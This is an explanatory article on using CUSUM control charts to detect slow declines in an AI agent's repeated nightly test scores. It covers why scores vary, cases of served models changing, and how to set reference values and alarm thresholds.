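# CUSUM charts for detecting gradual regression in repeated agent scores

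## Repeated agent scores and slow regression

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart detects when a measured quantity has moved away from its usual level. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The chart adds up how far each new measurement falls short of a target and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A long run of small shortfalls can therefore trigger the alarm even if no single one looks unusual.

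The measurements here come from an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as a web search or a code interpreter. A team that relies on an agent can give it a set of tasks every night and record how many it passes. Each scheduled round of testing is a session, and the number plotted for it, such as the share of tasks passed, is the session score. Regression here means a lasting fall in the level of these scores, not fitting lines to data.

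Repeated testing matters because an agent can change after its release without its users doing anything. Developers usually test a model once, at launch, and publish the results. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) objected to this practice and built a benchmark of about a hundred everyday tasks that costs less than $50 to run in full. They ran it daily on models from seven companies. In the second half of August 2026, accuracy varied enough from day to day that the three best models kept changing places. In an earlier trial, from 20 to 28 July, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to worsen within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after deployment. If ordinary daily variation can reorder the top models, it could also explain a nine-day dip, so a real decline is plausible mainly because of OpenAI's notice.

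### Why an unchanged agent scores differently each night

Some of the variation in repeated agent scores comes from deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and usually picks each one at random from a weighted list of candidates. A different pick early in a run can lead the agent to make a different tool call and, several steps later, fail the task.

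Turning off the randomness does not fully remove this variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that servers process requests in batches, that the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic for each one, and that successive requests often go to different processors. When they repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned varied around a steady average. Tools add further variation because search results change and websites time out.

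*Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) notes that agents' outputs vary across repeated runs on identical inputs. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one company's agent, compares such outcomes to "flaky" software tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an agent whose success rate dropped from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each run, independent of the other runs, the agent would have passed fewer than 2% of tasks all eight times. It must therefore have passed some tasks almost every time and others only about half the time.

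The number of tasks matters too. Take an agent tested nightly on 50 tasks with a target of 0.80, the target being the score it should average while nothing has changed. If each task is an independent draw with an 80% chance of success, which is a simplification, the standard deviation of the session score is

sigma = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057.

Scores of 0.74 or 0.86 are then unremarkable. Suppose the agent's true pass rate falls from 0.80 to 0.77. It fails one and a half more tasks a night on average, a shift of about half a sigma. One night's score can't reliably reveal this change, because an unchanged agent scores 0.76 or lower on about 29% of nights and the weakened agent scores 0.80 or higher on about 38%.

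### What lowers the score over time

Many causes lie with the company that serves the model. It may train the model further, change its system prompt, or store its weights at lower numerical precision to save money. It may also change only the hardware or software that runs the model.

Other causes of slow regression lie in the agent itself. An agent that keeps its conversation history has more text to process with each turn, and *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a dialogue even though the tasks got no harder. Replacing the history with a verified summary of the current state prevented the drop. However, Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an account of an investigation into OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reported that performance degraded with the number of times the agent had to compress a conversation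 to make room. Both findings concern single long conversations, so they apply to a nightly test only if the agent keeps its memory from one night to the next. If it starts every session blank, the scores can hold steady while users with long conversations get worse results.

Retrieval can also go stale. An agent that looks up answers in a document store will start to give outdated ones if nobody refreshes the store. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists evolving retrieval collections among the things that shift after deployment. A test set exposes outdated answers only if it includes tasks whose right answers change over time. Finally, if a second language model grades the agent, an unannounced update to the grader can change the scores even when the agent has not changed, as *Who Drifted* (2026) points out.

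### Evidence that served models change

The broadest evidence comes from the study by Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model. Benchmarks were too expensive to run this often. An earlier project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues instead sent each endpoint one short prompt, requested one token, and recorded the log probabilities the model assigned to the leading candidates for that token. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring an endpoint cost about 14 cents a year.

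To find changes, the study compared each window of 24 hourly samples with the adjacent window. It flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference for that endpoint. This strict rule still flagged 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at 7 providers. That is 0.86 per endpoint per year, or about one every fourteen months. The rate varied widely by provider. Fireworks had nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19. All but three of the 37 affected models with public weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable.

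No provider confirmed any particular change. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. More importantly, the method detects changes in a model's output probabilities but does not measure whether its answers got worse. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial change in how the system divides text into tokens. The method is also better at detecting abrupt changes than gradual ones, because it compares neighbouring windows and a slow decline leaves each day looking much like the one before. The researchers suggest trying CUSUM charts as an alternative. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detected changes from output tokens alone, which extends such monitoring to the many endpoints that do not reveal their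 probabilities.

Evidence of actual declines has to come from the companies' own accounts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems serving its Claude models. The first began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. A routine change on 29 August in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The other two faults began in late August and disrupted token selection, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

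Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It said that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. This is unsurprising, because with 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score on a test made up of one-request tasks would have fallen by less than a percentage point even if every misrouted request had ruined its task. The score of an agent that makes dozens of requests per task could have fallen further.

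A second case involves a drop close to the 3-point fall in the example. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its coding agent to three product changes, one of which was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic shipped the instruction on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The drop appeared in two different models, which makes chance a weaker explanation, although anyone who runs enough evaluations will find one that dips by chance.

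Tibo reported that OpenAI's investigation of Codex found no single large cause for the perceived decline, only a mixture of shifts in behaviour and smaller faults, including some older hardware that performed slightly worse on evaluations. Problems of this size can last. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a catalogue of silent failures in one production agent system, found that some lasted for weeks and that people reading the agent's output discovered roughly 70% of them. The catalogue shows which failures got past the automated tests, but not how good those tests were, because it leaves out the failures they caught.

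### Control charts

Many teams already plot their scores. *Who Drifted* describes the usual arrangement, in which a dashboard tracks a rolling average and the on-call engineers get a message when it drifts down. Teams still have to decide how large a drop should trigger the message, and control charts are the standard statistical method for setting that threshold.

Walter Shewhart devised the first control chart at Bell Labs in 1924 to help engineers separate the ordinary variation of a manufacturing process from variation with a specific cause that they could find and remove. The chart plots each measurement around a centre line, with limits three standard deviations above and below it. Engineers investigate when a point falls outside the limits. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, an unchanged process produces such a point about once in every 370 measurements.

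For the nightly agent, only the lower limit matters. It is 0.80 − 3 × 0.057, or about 0.63, so the chart raises an alarm when the agent passes 31 tasks or fewer. If the pass rate collapsed to 0.50, the chart would have about a 97% chance of raising an alarm on the first night. After the 3-point fall, however, the agent drops below the limit only about once in 82 nights, compared with about once in 400 for an unchanged agent. The team would wait nearly twelve weeks on average for an alarm, and it would then look like one bad night. Tightening the limit would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

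The weakness of Shewhart's limit is that it applies to each point alone, regardless of earlier points. In *Biometrika*, Page proposed keeping a running total of the shortfalls, after subtracting a small allowance from each, and acting when the total grew too large. A single night at 0.76 means little, but the total rises noticeably over a month in which most nights fall a little short.

Page also judged such a scheme by its average run length. A chart's run length is the number of sessions from its start to its alarm, and Page used the average because run length varies by chance. While nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so a long average run length means the team seldom investigates for no reason. Once quality has dropped, the average run length measures delay and should be short. For an agent that declines partway through the record, the detection delay is the number of sessions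 from the start of the real decline to the alarm.

Scores can decline in a step or a ramp. A step is a sudden drop that lasts, as when a company ships a bad instruction and leaves it in place. A ramp grows session by session, as when a document store gets out of date. A decline can also involve more than one step. Anthropic's routing fault began as a very small step and became a larger one three weeks later. On a plot of noisy scores, a few small steps in a row are hard to tell from a ramp.

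Xie proposes to treat the monitoring of deployed language models in general as this kind of problem. Each interaction, or in a nightly test each session, yields a score Zₜ, and the alarm time τ is the first t at which

Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b.

Here W is a statistic computed from all the scores so far, and b is a threshold chosen to control false alarms while the system still behaves as it did in a reference period. Shewhart's chart computes W from the latest score only, while Page's uses the running total. The article is a discussion piece without experiments, and it does not prescribe a particular score or statistic. In its simplest version, the textbook model assumes that scores follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, but Xie acknowledges that a deployed system's scores may depend on the system's past and may keep shifting after a change begins, as they do in a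 ramp. Xie says an alarm should lead to a definite action, such as an audit, a human review, a fallback or the suspension of a feature.

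## How the chart adds up small shortfalls

Page's running total is one choice for the statistic W in Xie's alarm rule, and updating it takes one line of arithmetic per session. Let xₜ be the score of session t and Sₜ the total after that session, starting from S₀ = 0. A chart that looks for declines updates the total by

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (target − xₜ) − K)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds H.

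The difference target − xₜ is the session's shortfall, which is positive when the agent scored below target and negative when it scored above. K is the reference value, an allowance subtracted from every shortfall so that a score just under target adds nothing. H is the threshold, and its size depends on how many false alarms the team will tolerate. Taking the larger of zero and the new sum keeps the total from going negative. The target stays fixed here, whereas the related Page–Hinkley test compares each score with the running average of the scores so far.

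For the nightly agent, whose sigma is 0.057, setting K to half a sigma and H to five sigma gives K ≈ 0.028 and H ≈ 0.283. The target is 40 passes out of 50 tasks, and K allows a shortfall of about 1.4 tasks a night. A night with 39 passes therefore lowers the running total slightly, while a night with 38 raises it by 0.6 of a task. The alarm comes when the total exceeds H, which is about 14 tasks.

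Statisticians usually write the same rule in units of sigma. With zₜ = (target − xₜ)/sigma, it becomes

sₜ = max(0, sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with an alarm when sₜ > h,

where K = k × sigma and H = h × sigma. The nightly chart then has k = 0.5 and h = 5. Both forms raise the alarm at the same session. The standardised one lets a team use the same k and h for several tests whose scores vary by different amounts.

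### Fourteen nights on the chart

The scores below are invented. The agent works normally for five nights and then gets worse. The last column is a running sum of score minus target, with no allowance and no floor at zero.

| Session | Tasks passed | Score | Shortfall − K | Total Sₜ | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.82 | −0.048 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.012 | 0.012 | −0.02 |
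| 3 | 42 | 0.84 | −0.068 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 39 | 0.78 | −0.008 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.80 | −0.028 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.052 | 0.052 | −0.08 |
| 7 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.012 | 0.064 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.072 | 0.136 | −0.22 |
| 9 | 39 | 0.78 | −0.008 | 0.128 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.052 | 0.180 | −0.32 |
| 11 | 41 | 0.82 | −0.048 | 0.132 | −0.30 |
| 12 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.072 | 0.204 | −0.40 |
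| 13 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.032 | 0.236 | −0.46 |
| 14 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.072 | 0.308 (alarm) | −0.56 |

The total passes the decision limit of 0.283 in session 14. The lowest score in the record is 0.70, which is 1.8 sigma below target, and an unchanged agent scores that low or lower in about 6% of sessions. A Shewhart chart would not have signaled, because no score reached its limit of 0.63. The score in session 11 was above target, but it offset only part of what the previous five sessions had added to the total.

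The total also gives a rough estimate of the agent's new level. The total was last zero after session 5 and has risen to 0.308 in the nine sessions since, an average of 0.034 per session beyond the allowance of 0.028. The estimate is 0.80 − 0.028 − 0.034 ≈ 0.738, which is the average score of those nine sessions.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, applies the same estimate to 15 simulated values with a standard deviation of 5, whose average rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh value. No value falls outside the 3-sigma limits, but a CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises the alarm at the twelfth. The total had been above zero since the second value, so the estimate averages six values from before the change with five from after it. This makes the estimated new level too low, at 55.2. The estimate can also make a decline look larger than it is, because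 an alarm is most likely just after some scores that are low by chance.

### The floor at zero

If the chart kept the allowance but let the total go negative, the first five nights in the table would have brought the total down to −0.140. After session 14 it would have been only 0.168, well short of the threshold. The negative total from those five ordinary nights would have offset part of the decline.

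A longer record makes this much worse, because the longer an agent had worked well, the longer its decline would go unnoticed. While the agent is unchanged, each night lowers the total by 0.028 on average, so after 100 nights it would stand near −2.8. If the pass rate then fell by one sigma, or 5.7 points, the total would rise by only 0.028 a night and take about another 100 nights to get back to zero.

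The floor removes this credit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the floored total equals the unfloored total minus the unfloored total's lowest value so far. In the example, this is 0.168 − (−0.140) = 0.308. Using the floor is the same as trying every possible starting session for the decline and keeping the one that gives the largest sum. In his short review *The CUSUM algorithm*, Granjon (2014) estimates that the change began in the session after that lowest point, which here is session 6.

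Because the floor stops the total from falling below zero, an unchanged agent cannot save up high scores to offset a later run of bad luck. Chance shortfalls will eventually carry the total from zero to the threshold, so every CUSUM chart will at some point raise a false alarm.

### The plain cumulative sum and the V-mask

Some CUSUM charts omit the allowance and the floor and plot only the running sum of deviations from target. *CUSUM*, a paper on early feedback about performance in medical procedures, plots this sum for a series of successes and failures. With a target of nine successes in ten, each failure raises the sum by 0.9 and each success lowers it by 0.1. While performance is acceptable, these changes tend to cancel out and the line stays level.

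The slope of such a plot shows how far the agent's average lies from target. In the table, the plain sum stays near zero for five sessions and then falls by about 0.06 per session because the average is now that far below target. According to the manual of the statistics program JMP, the shift occurred where the slope changes. The plain sum is therefore useful for dating a decline.

Setting an alarm on the plain sum is harder. Because random deviations never cancel exactly, the sum wanders further from zero as the record grows. After 100 sessions with an unchanged agent, its standard deviation is 0.057 × √100 = 0.57, which is twice H. A fixed limit wide enough for a long record would be too wide for a short one. Looking for slopes by eye has a similar problem, because a wandering line often appears to have them.

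The statistician George Barnard proposed a solution in 1959, the V-mask. The user lays this sideways V over the plot so that its arms open backwards from the latest point. Any earlier point outside the arms triggers an alarm. When the plot sums score minus target, an earlier point above the upper arm signals a decline. The upper arm starts H above the latest plotted sum and rises by K for each session further back.

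After session 14 the plain sum is −0.56. Nine sessions back, at session 5, the upper arm is at −0.56 + 0.283 + 9 × 0.028 ≈ −0.025. The sum there was 0.00, above the arm, so the mask raises an alarm. A night earlier, the arm was at about 0.047 at session 5, above the sum, so there was no alarm. The running total gave the same answer on both nights, as expected. SAS states in its statistics software documentation that a V-mask with a given h and k is equivalent to two one-sided charts with the same values, one for rises and one for declines.

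Older descriptions specify the mask by the angle of its arms and by how far its tip lies ahead of the latest point. *To Compare Time-Weighted Graphs to Evaluate the Inclination of the Acetabular Component*, a study of hip replacements, gives the conversion from h and k. The tip lies h/k sessions ahead, which is ten for the nightly chart. If one session on the horizontal axis takes up as much space as one sigma on the vertical axis, the tangent of the angle between each arm and the horizontal is k, so the angle is about 26.6 degrees. Redrawing the plot at another scale changes the angle, which makes mistakes easy. According to *RIDES*, a paper on detecting intrusions in sensor networks, people rarely use the V-mask now, and the running total suits computers better.

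### Why the reference value is half the decline

So far K has been an arbitrary allowance. Its usual value follows from asking how strongly each score favours the view that the agent has declined. Suppose session scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma. Their mean is the target while nothing has changed, and target − D after a decline of size D. For any score x, one can compute how many times likelier it is under the decline than under no change. The logarithm of that number is the log-likelihood ratio,

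ℓ(x) = [(x − target)² − (x − target + D)²] / (2 sigma²).

Multiplying out the squares leaves

ℓ(x) = (D / sigma²) × [(target − x) − D/2].

The square bracket contains the session's shortfall minus half the decline. The factor in front is the same for every session, so dividing by it changes only the units of the threshold. Adding up the evidence for a decline of size D therefore amounts to subtracting K = D/2 from each session's shortfall and adding up the results. In units of sigma, k is half the decline the team wants to catch.

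K is half the fall the chart is designed to detect because the normal curves for unchanged and declined agents have the same width, so they cross midway between their means. A score above the midpoint is more likely to come from an unchanged agent and should lower the total, while a score below it is more likely to come from a declined agent and should raise it. With K = 0.028, the nightly chart is designed to detect a fall of one sigma, from 0.80 to about 0.743. The midpoint is 0.772, so 39 passes lower the total and 38 raise it. Pass counts are only approximately normal, and a version of the chart for individual passes and failures uses their exact probabilities instead.

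In the same derivation, a threshold of h = 5 corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 5 for a decline of one sigma, and e⁵ is about 148. When the chart raises an alarm, the scores since the total was last zero are therefore more than 148 times as likely under a 5.7-point fall as under no change. This ratio is not the odds that the agent has declined, which also depend on how often agents decline. Large ratios will sometimes arise by chance, because the chart repeats the comparison every night and uses the starting date that makes the scores look worst.

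*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) states that, for the method to work, the amount added at each step should average below zero before the change and above zero after it. With K = D/2, the average is −K for an unchanged agent and +K after a decline of exactly D. The total therefore keeps returning to zero while the agent is unchanged and climbs once the agent has declined.

### A test that starts again

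The same recursion can also be derived from an older method, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test helps an inspector decide between two hypotheses with as little data as possible. After each observation, the inspector adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running sum. The inspector decides that there is a difference if the sum reaches an upper boundary, and that there is none if it reaches a lower boundary. Otherwise, the inspector takes another observation.

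Monitoring continues after a test finds nothing wrong, because the agent could decline the next day. Page proposed starting a new test whenever the previous one ended in favour of no change, and setting the lower boundary at zero. This divides the 14 nightly sessions into five tests. The first covered session 1, the second covered sessions 2 and 3, and the third and fourth covered sessions 4 and 5 respectively. The fifth began with session 6 and ran for nine sessions until it crossed the upper boundary.

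Page chose zero by intuition, and later proofs supported his choice. As Xie and colleagues recount, Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, practically no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. Later proofs removed the rarity condition for a slightly modified chart. These results assume that scores are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known exactly, so they apply only to a decline of the size the user chose in advance. An agent's decline could be of any size, so the chart's performance when that choice is wrong also matters.

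### A reference value that is too small or too large

After a decline of size d, the total rises by d − K per session on average. If the allowance K is too large, it cancels most of the decline, so the total keeps falling back to zero and the alarm goes off only after a chance run of especially low scores. If K is too small, it subtracts too little to bring the total back to zero while the agent is unchanged, so ordinary variation can push the total over the threshold.

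Both effects are large if the team leaves h at 5. With k = 0.5, the nightly chart raises a false alarm about once every 940 nights. With k = 0.1, it raises one about every 60 nights. With k = 1, false alarms practically stop, but the chart takes about two years on average to detect the fall from 0.80 to 0.77. These figures come from David Siegmund's approximation, which Granjon uses to plot average run lengths and which assumes independent, normally distributed scores.

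A fairer comparison adjusts h along with k so that every chart has the same false-alarm rate. The table shows the average number of nights a chart takes to raise an alarm, starting from a total of zero, for three sizes of sudden, lasting decline.

| k | h | 3-point fall | 5.7-point fall | 11.3-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 14.5 | 34 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.27 | 8.1 | 28 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 34 | 10 | 4 |
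| 1.00 | 2.6 | 68 | 14 | 3 |

The chart detects each decline soonest in the row where k is half the decline's size in sigma units. A 3-point fall is 0.53 sigma, so its best k is 0.27. A moderate error in k adds little delay. Detecting the 3-point fall takes six more nights with k = 0.5 than with the ideal value, and 40 more with k = 1. A k that is too small adds less delay here than one that is too large, but it slows the detection of every larger fall, and larger falls do the most harm per day.

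The same problem arises in monitoring hospitals. The paper *CGR-CUSUM* notes that several charts for the survival of patients or implants require the user to specify an expected increase in the failure rate, and may detect a deterioration late if the user gets this wrong.

### Choosing the decline that matters

The size of decline a team should look for depends on how much harm it would do, which can't be calculated from the chart. JMP's manual says the user must determine the smallest change in the mean that they consider important. Granjon recommends the most likely size of change, or the smallest if several sizes are possible. For an agent, the likely size is usually unknown. A bad instruction, a stale document store and a misrouted server can each lower the score by a different amount, so the harm a decline would do is the better guide.

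If a company's agent handles 1,000 jobs a day and its success rate on real jobs falls by as much as its test score, a 5.7-point fall causes 57 extra failures a day. With k = 0.5, the alarm comes after ten nights on average, after nearly 600 extra failures. A 3-point fall causes only 30 extra failures a day, but the alarm takes 34 nights, so the smaller fall causes more extra failures in total, about 1,000.

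Basseville and Nikiforov (1993) make the same point about machines in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*. Their example is a navigation system in which small sensor faults add up over time to a serious error in a plane's estimated position. Early warning of slight deviations in an industrial process also helps its operators plan inspections and repairs.

With k = 0.27, the 3-point fall would produce about 840 extra failures before the alarm instead of 1,000, and the 5.7-point fall about 660 instead of 600. If every failure does equal harm, the smaller k is safer because it reduces the larger of the two failure counts. If large declines do disproportionately more harm, for example because customers tolerate an occasional failure but leave when failures become common, k = 0.5 is better. The nightly example keeps k = 0.5, which makes K 2.8 points. A decline smaller than K does not raise the chart's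 total on average.

Setting the chart for smaller and smaller declines soon stops being useful because they take too long to detect. In their survey, Xie and colleagues simulate a series whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a plot. A CUSUM chart set for exactly this shift detected it after 60 observations, but that was a lucky run. Siegmund's approximation gives an average delay of nearly 250 observations for the same chart when its total starts at zero, with a false alarm about once in 1,000 observations. For the nightly agent, a tenth of a standard deviation is about half a percentage point, and a team would wait about eight months on average to detect it. A team that needs to catch a decline this small has to make its scores less noisy first.

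The generalised likelihood ratio method avoids the need to choose a size of decline in advance. It estimates the date and size of the decline from the scores and measures the evidence for that best-fitting decline. Granjon argues that the method is unsuitable for real-time monitoring because the computation grows with the number of observations. This is a serious problem for a sensor that produces thousands of readings a second, but a minor one for an agent that produces one score a night. The better reason to prefer a fixed k is that anyone can check the arithmetic by hand and see which nights caused the alarm.

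However the team chooses k, it should do so before looking at the scores it wants to judge. If it tries several values on the same record and keeps the one that raises an alarm, the chart's false-alarm rate no longer applies.

### A second chart for rises

The chart described so far is one-sided and ignores improvements. A chart for rises reverses the shortfall:

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − target) − K).

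A two-sided chart runs both totals and raises an alarm when either exceeds H. The totals must stay separate, or good nights would again cancel bad ones. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on surgical outcomes, describes the same arrangement, with one score for deterioration in care and another for improvement. In the 14 nights above, the upward total never exceeds 0.012.

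An agent's score can rise without the agent improving. The test answers could have leaked onto web pages that the agent can search, or a new version of the grading model could be more lenient. A real improvement also matters because it makes the target out of date. Suppose the target is 0.80, and the agent improves to 0.86 but later falls back to 0.80. The downward chart would miss this six-point drop because it still compares every score with 0.80. An upward chart would probably have raised an alarm after the improvement and prompted the team to review the target.

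The second chart brings false alarms of its own. Granjon gives the rule for combining them when scores are independent and normal:

1/ARL0 (both) = 1/ARL0 (down) + 1/ARL0 (up).

ARL0, the in-control average run length, is Page's average run length while nothing has changed. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, each chart has an ARL0 of about 930 sessions, and the pair has about 465. For the nightly agent, running both charts therefore gives a false alarm roughly every fifteen months, compared with every two and a half years for one chart. If nobody would investigate a rise, the downward chart alone is enough. A team that wants both can give the upward chart a higher threshold, so that most false alarms come from the downward chart.

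## Choosing the alarm threshold

Once the team has chosen k, the threshold h determines how often the chart raises a false alarm. The statistical software company SigmaXL gives 4 or 5 as the typical value of h, but the earlier figures for h = 5 show that the same h can produce more false alarms with one k than with another.

The team should fix k, decide what ARL0 it needs, and then solve for the threshold h. ARL0 is the average number of sessions before a false alarm, so the time it represents depends on the testing schedule. An ARL0 of 938 sessions means a false alarm about every 2.6 years for an agent tested nightly, every 18 years for one tested weekly and every 39 days for one tested hourly. It is easier to choose an acceptable time between false alarms first and then convert it to sessions. A team that tests nightly and can accept one false alarm a year needs an ARL0 of 365.

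### Siegmund's approximation

The run lengths quoted earlier for different values of k come from Siegmund's formula for a one-sided chart that starts from zero. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, use it to avoid lengthy simulations. It reads

ARL ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166.

The shift is the decline in units of sigma, and it is zero for an unchanged agent. Δ is the average change in the total per session, ignoring the floor at zero. The 1.166 corrects for overshoot, because the total moves in jumps and usually lands some way past the threshold, or below zero, when it crosses either one.

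For the unchanged nightly agent, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, Δ is −0.5 and b is 6.166. The exponential is e^6.166 ≈ 476.3, so

ARL0 ≈ (476.3 − 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 938 sessions.

When the shift equals k, Δ is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Replacing the exponential with the first three terms of its series, 1 − 2Δb + 2Δ²b², reduces the formula to b², which is 38 sessions here. This corresponds to a 2.8-point decline, where the total has no tendency to rise or fall and reaches the threshold only through random variation.

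SAS publishes run-length tables that it calculated by a more exact method, so they provide a check.

| h (k = 0.5) | ARL0, Siegmund | ARL0, SAS | Average run length after a one-sigma decline, Siegmund | Same, SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 335.4 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 938 | 930.9 | 10.3 | 10.4 |

The formula overstates ARL0 by less than 1%, but it is less accurate for very large declines. For a shift of 3.5 sigma, the formula gave an average of 1.50 sessions, while Chen and colleagues' simulations gave 1.73. These figures contradict their claim that the error is at most 2%. This error hardly matters for choosing h, because that choice depends on the run length of an unchanged agent.

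Siegmund's formula can also catch errors in published values. For k = 0.25 and h = 6, SAS lists a one-sided ARL0 of 350.80, while the formula gives 251. SAS lists 125.40 for the two-sided chart with the same settings. This should be half the one-sided value, which would then be 250.80, so the 350.80 is almost certainly a misprint. A team that used it would expect 40% more time between false alarms than it would get.

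Raising the threshold h from 4 to 5 nearly triples ARL0 but adds only two sessions to the average run length after a one-sigma decline. TU Berlin's course text *CUSUM and Change Detection* gives the general rule that ARL0 grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. With k = 0.5, each extra unit of h multiplies ARL0 by about e, or 2.7, so false alarms can be made rare with fairly little added delay.

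To find h for a chosen ARL0, the team can rearrange the formula. With k = 0.5 it becomes

b = ln(ARL0/2 + 1 + b).

Because b appears on both sides, the team guesses a value, calculates the right-hand side and puts the result back in as the next guess. For an ARL0 of 365, a first guess of 5 gives 5.239, and the next round gives 5.240. Subtracting 1.166 leaves h ≈ 4.07, which is a threshold H of 0.230 on the score scale, or about 11.5 tasks. In the invented record of fourteen nights, this lower threshold would have triggered the alarm one night earlier, at session 13.

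Thresholds worked out this way hold only while sigma stays the same. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* (2025) lists constant variance as an assumption behind its run-length figures. If the team cuts the test from 50 tasks to 25 to save money and leaves K and H alone, sigma rises from 0.057 to 0.080, so in units of sigma k falls to 0.35 and h to 3.5. ARL0 then drops from 938 sessions to about 94, which makes false alarms about ten times as frequent.

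### Calculating run lengths with a Markov chain

Siegmund's formula covers only normal scores. Brook and Evans published a more general method in 1972. *Analysis and Design of One- and Two-Sided Cusum Charts* (Dunbar, 2007) lists it as one of the three common ways to evaluate a chart, along with simulation and integral equations. The method works because the total is a Markov chain, which means that tomorrow's total depends only on today's total and tomorrow's score.

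The calculation starts by dividing the range from 0 to h into cells. For h = 5, a very coarse grid might have five cells. The lowest covers totals from 0 to 0.56, and the other four are each 1.11 wide, with centres at 1.11, 2.22, 3.33 and 4.44. A sixth state represents the alarm, and the chain stops when it reaches that state.

The next step is to calculate the probability that one session moves the total from each cell to every other cell, treating the total as being at the centre of its cell. An unchanged agent in the lowest cell has an 85.4% chance of staying there and a 13.0% chance of moving up one cell. In the highest cell, the total is about 4.44, so an alarm requires the shortfall minus the allowance to exceed 0.56 sigma. The shortfall must therefore exceed 1.06 sigma, which has a probability of 14.6%.

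Now let Lᵢ be the average number of sessions until the alarm, starting from cell i. One session always passes, after which the chain is in cell j with probability pᵢⱼ and has Lⱼ sessions to go on average. This gives one equation for each cell,

Lᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ Lⱼ,

where the sum leaves out the alarm state because no sessions remain once the chain is there. Five cells give five linear equations in five unknowns. The solution for the lowest cell is the ARL0 of a chart that starts from zero.

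This grid gives about 710, well below the 931 in SAS's table, because moving every total to the centre of a wide cell adds variation that the real chart does not have. Finer grids fix this. SAS's *Cusum ARLs Using Markov Chain*, a program based on a refinement by Hawkins, doubles the number of cells up to 128 and extrapolates from the successive answers, stopping once the estimate changes by less than 0.1%.

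Applying the same transition probabilities n times gives the chance of an alarm by session n, and therefore the full distribution of the run length. The integral-equation method treats the total as continuous and replaces the sum over cells with an integral. According to *A comparison of the Markov chain and the integral equation*, the two methods give identical answers when the integral is approximated by the midpoint rule, so a team can use whichever its software offers. R Documentation's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* describes a function in the free statistics language R that computes the average run length from k, h and the true mean.

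### When scores do not follow the normal curve

The nightly agent's pass count is lopsided. It can exceed the target of 40 by at most 10 tasks but fall short by as many as 40. Very bad nights are therefore more common than the normal curve implies. An unchanged agent falls three sigma or more below target, to 31 passes or fewer, about once in 400 nights. Under a normal curve, that would happen only about once in 740 nights.

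A Markov chain can calculate the ARL0 exactly for binomial scores. If K is 1.4 tasks, the total is always a multiple of 0.2 tasks, so it has 71 possible values from zero to the threshold of about 14 tasks. Each value gets its own state, and the transition probabilities come from the binomial distribution, so there is no grid error. An approximation like Siegmund's, but using the binomial distribution instead of the normal, gives an ARL0 of roughly 650 sessions, about 30% below the normal figure of 938. Raising h from 5 to about 5.4 would make up the difference. The calculations below use 938 for comparability.

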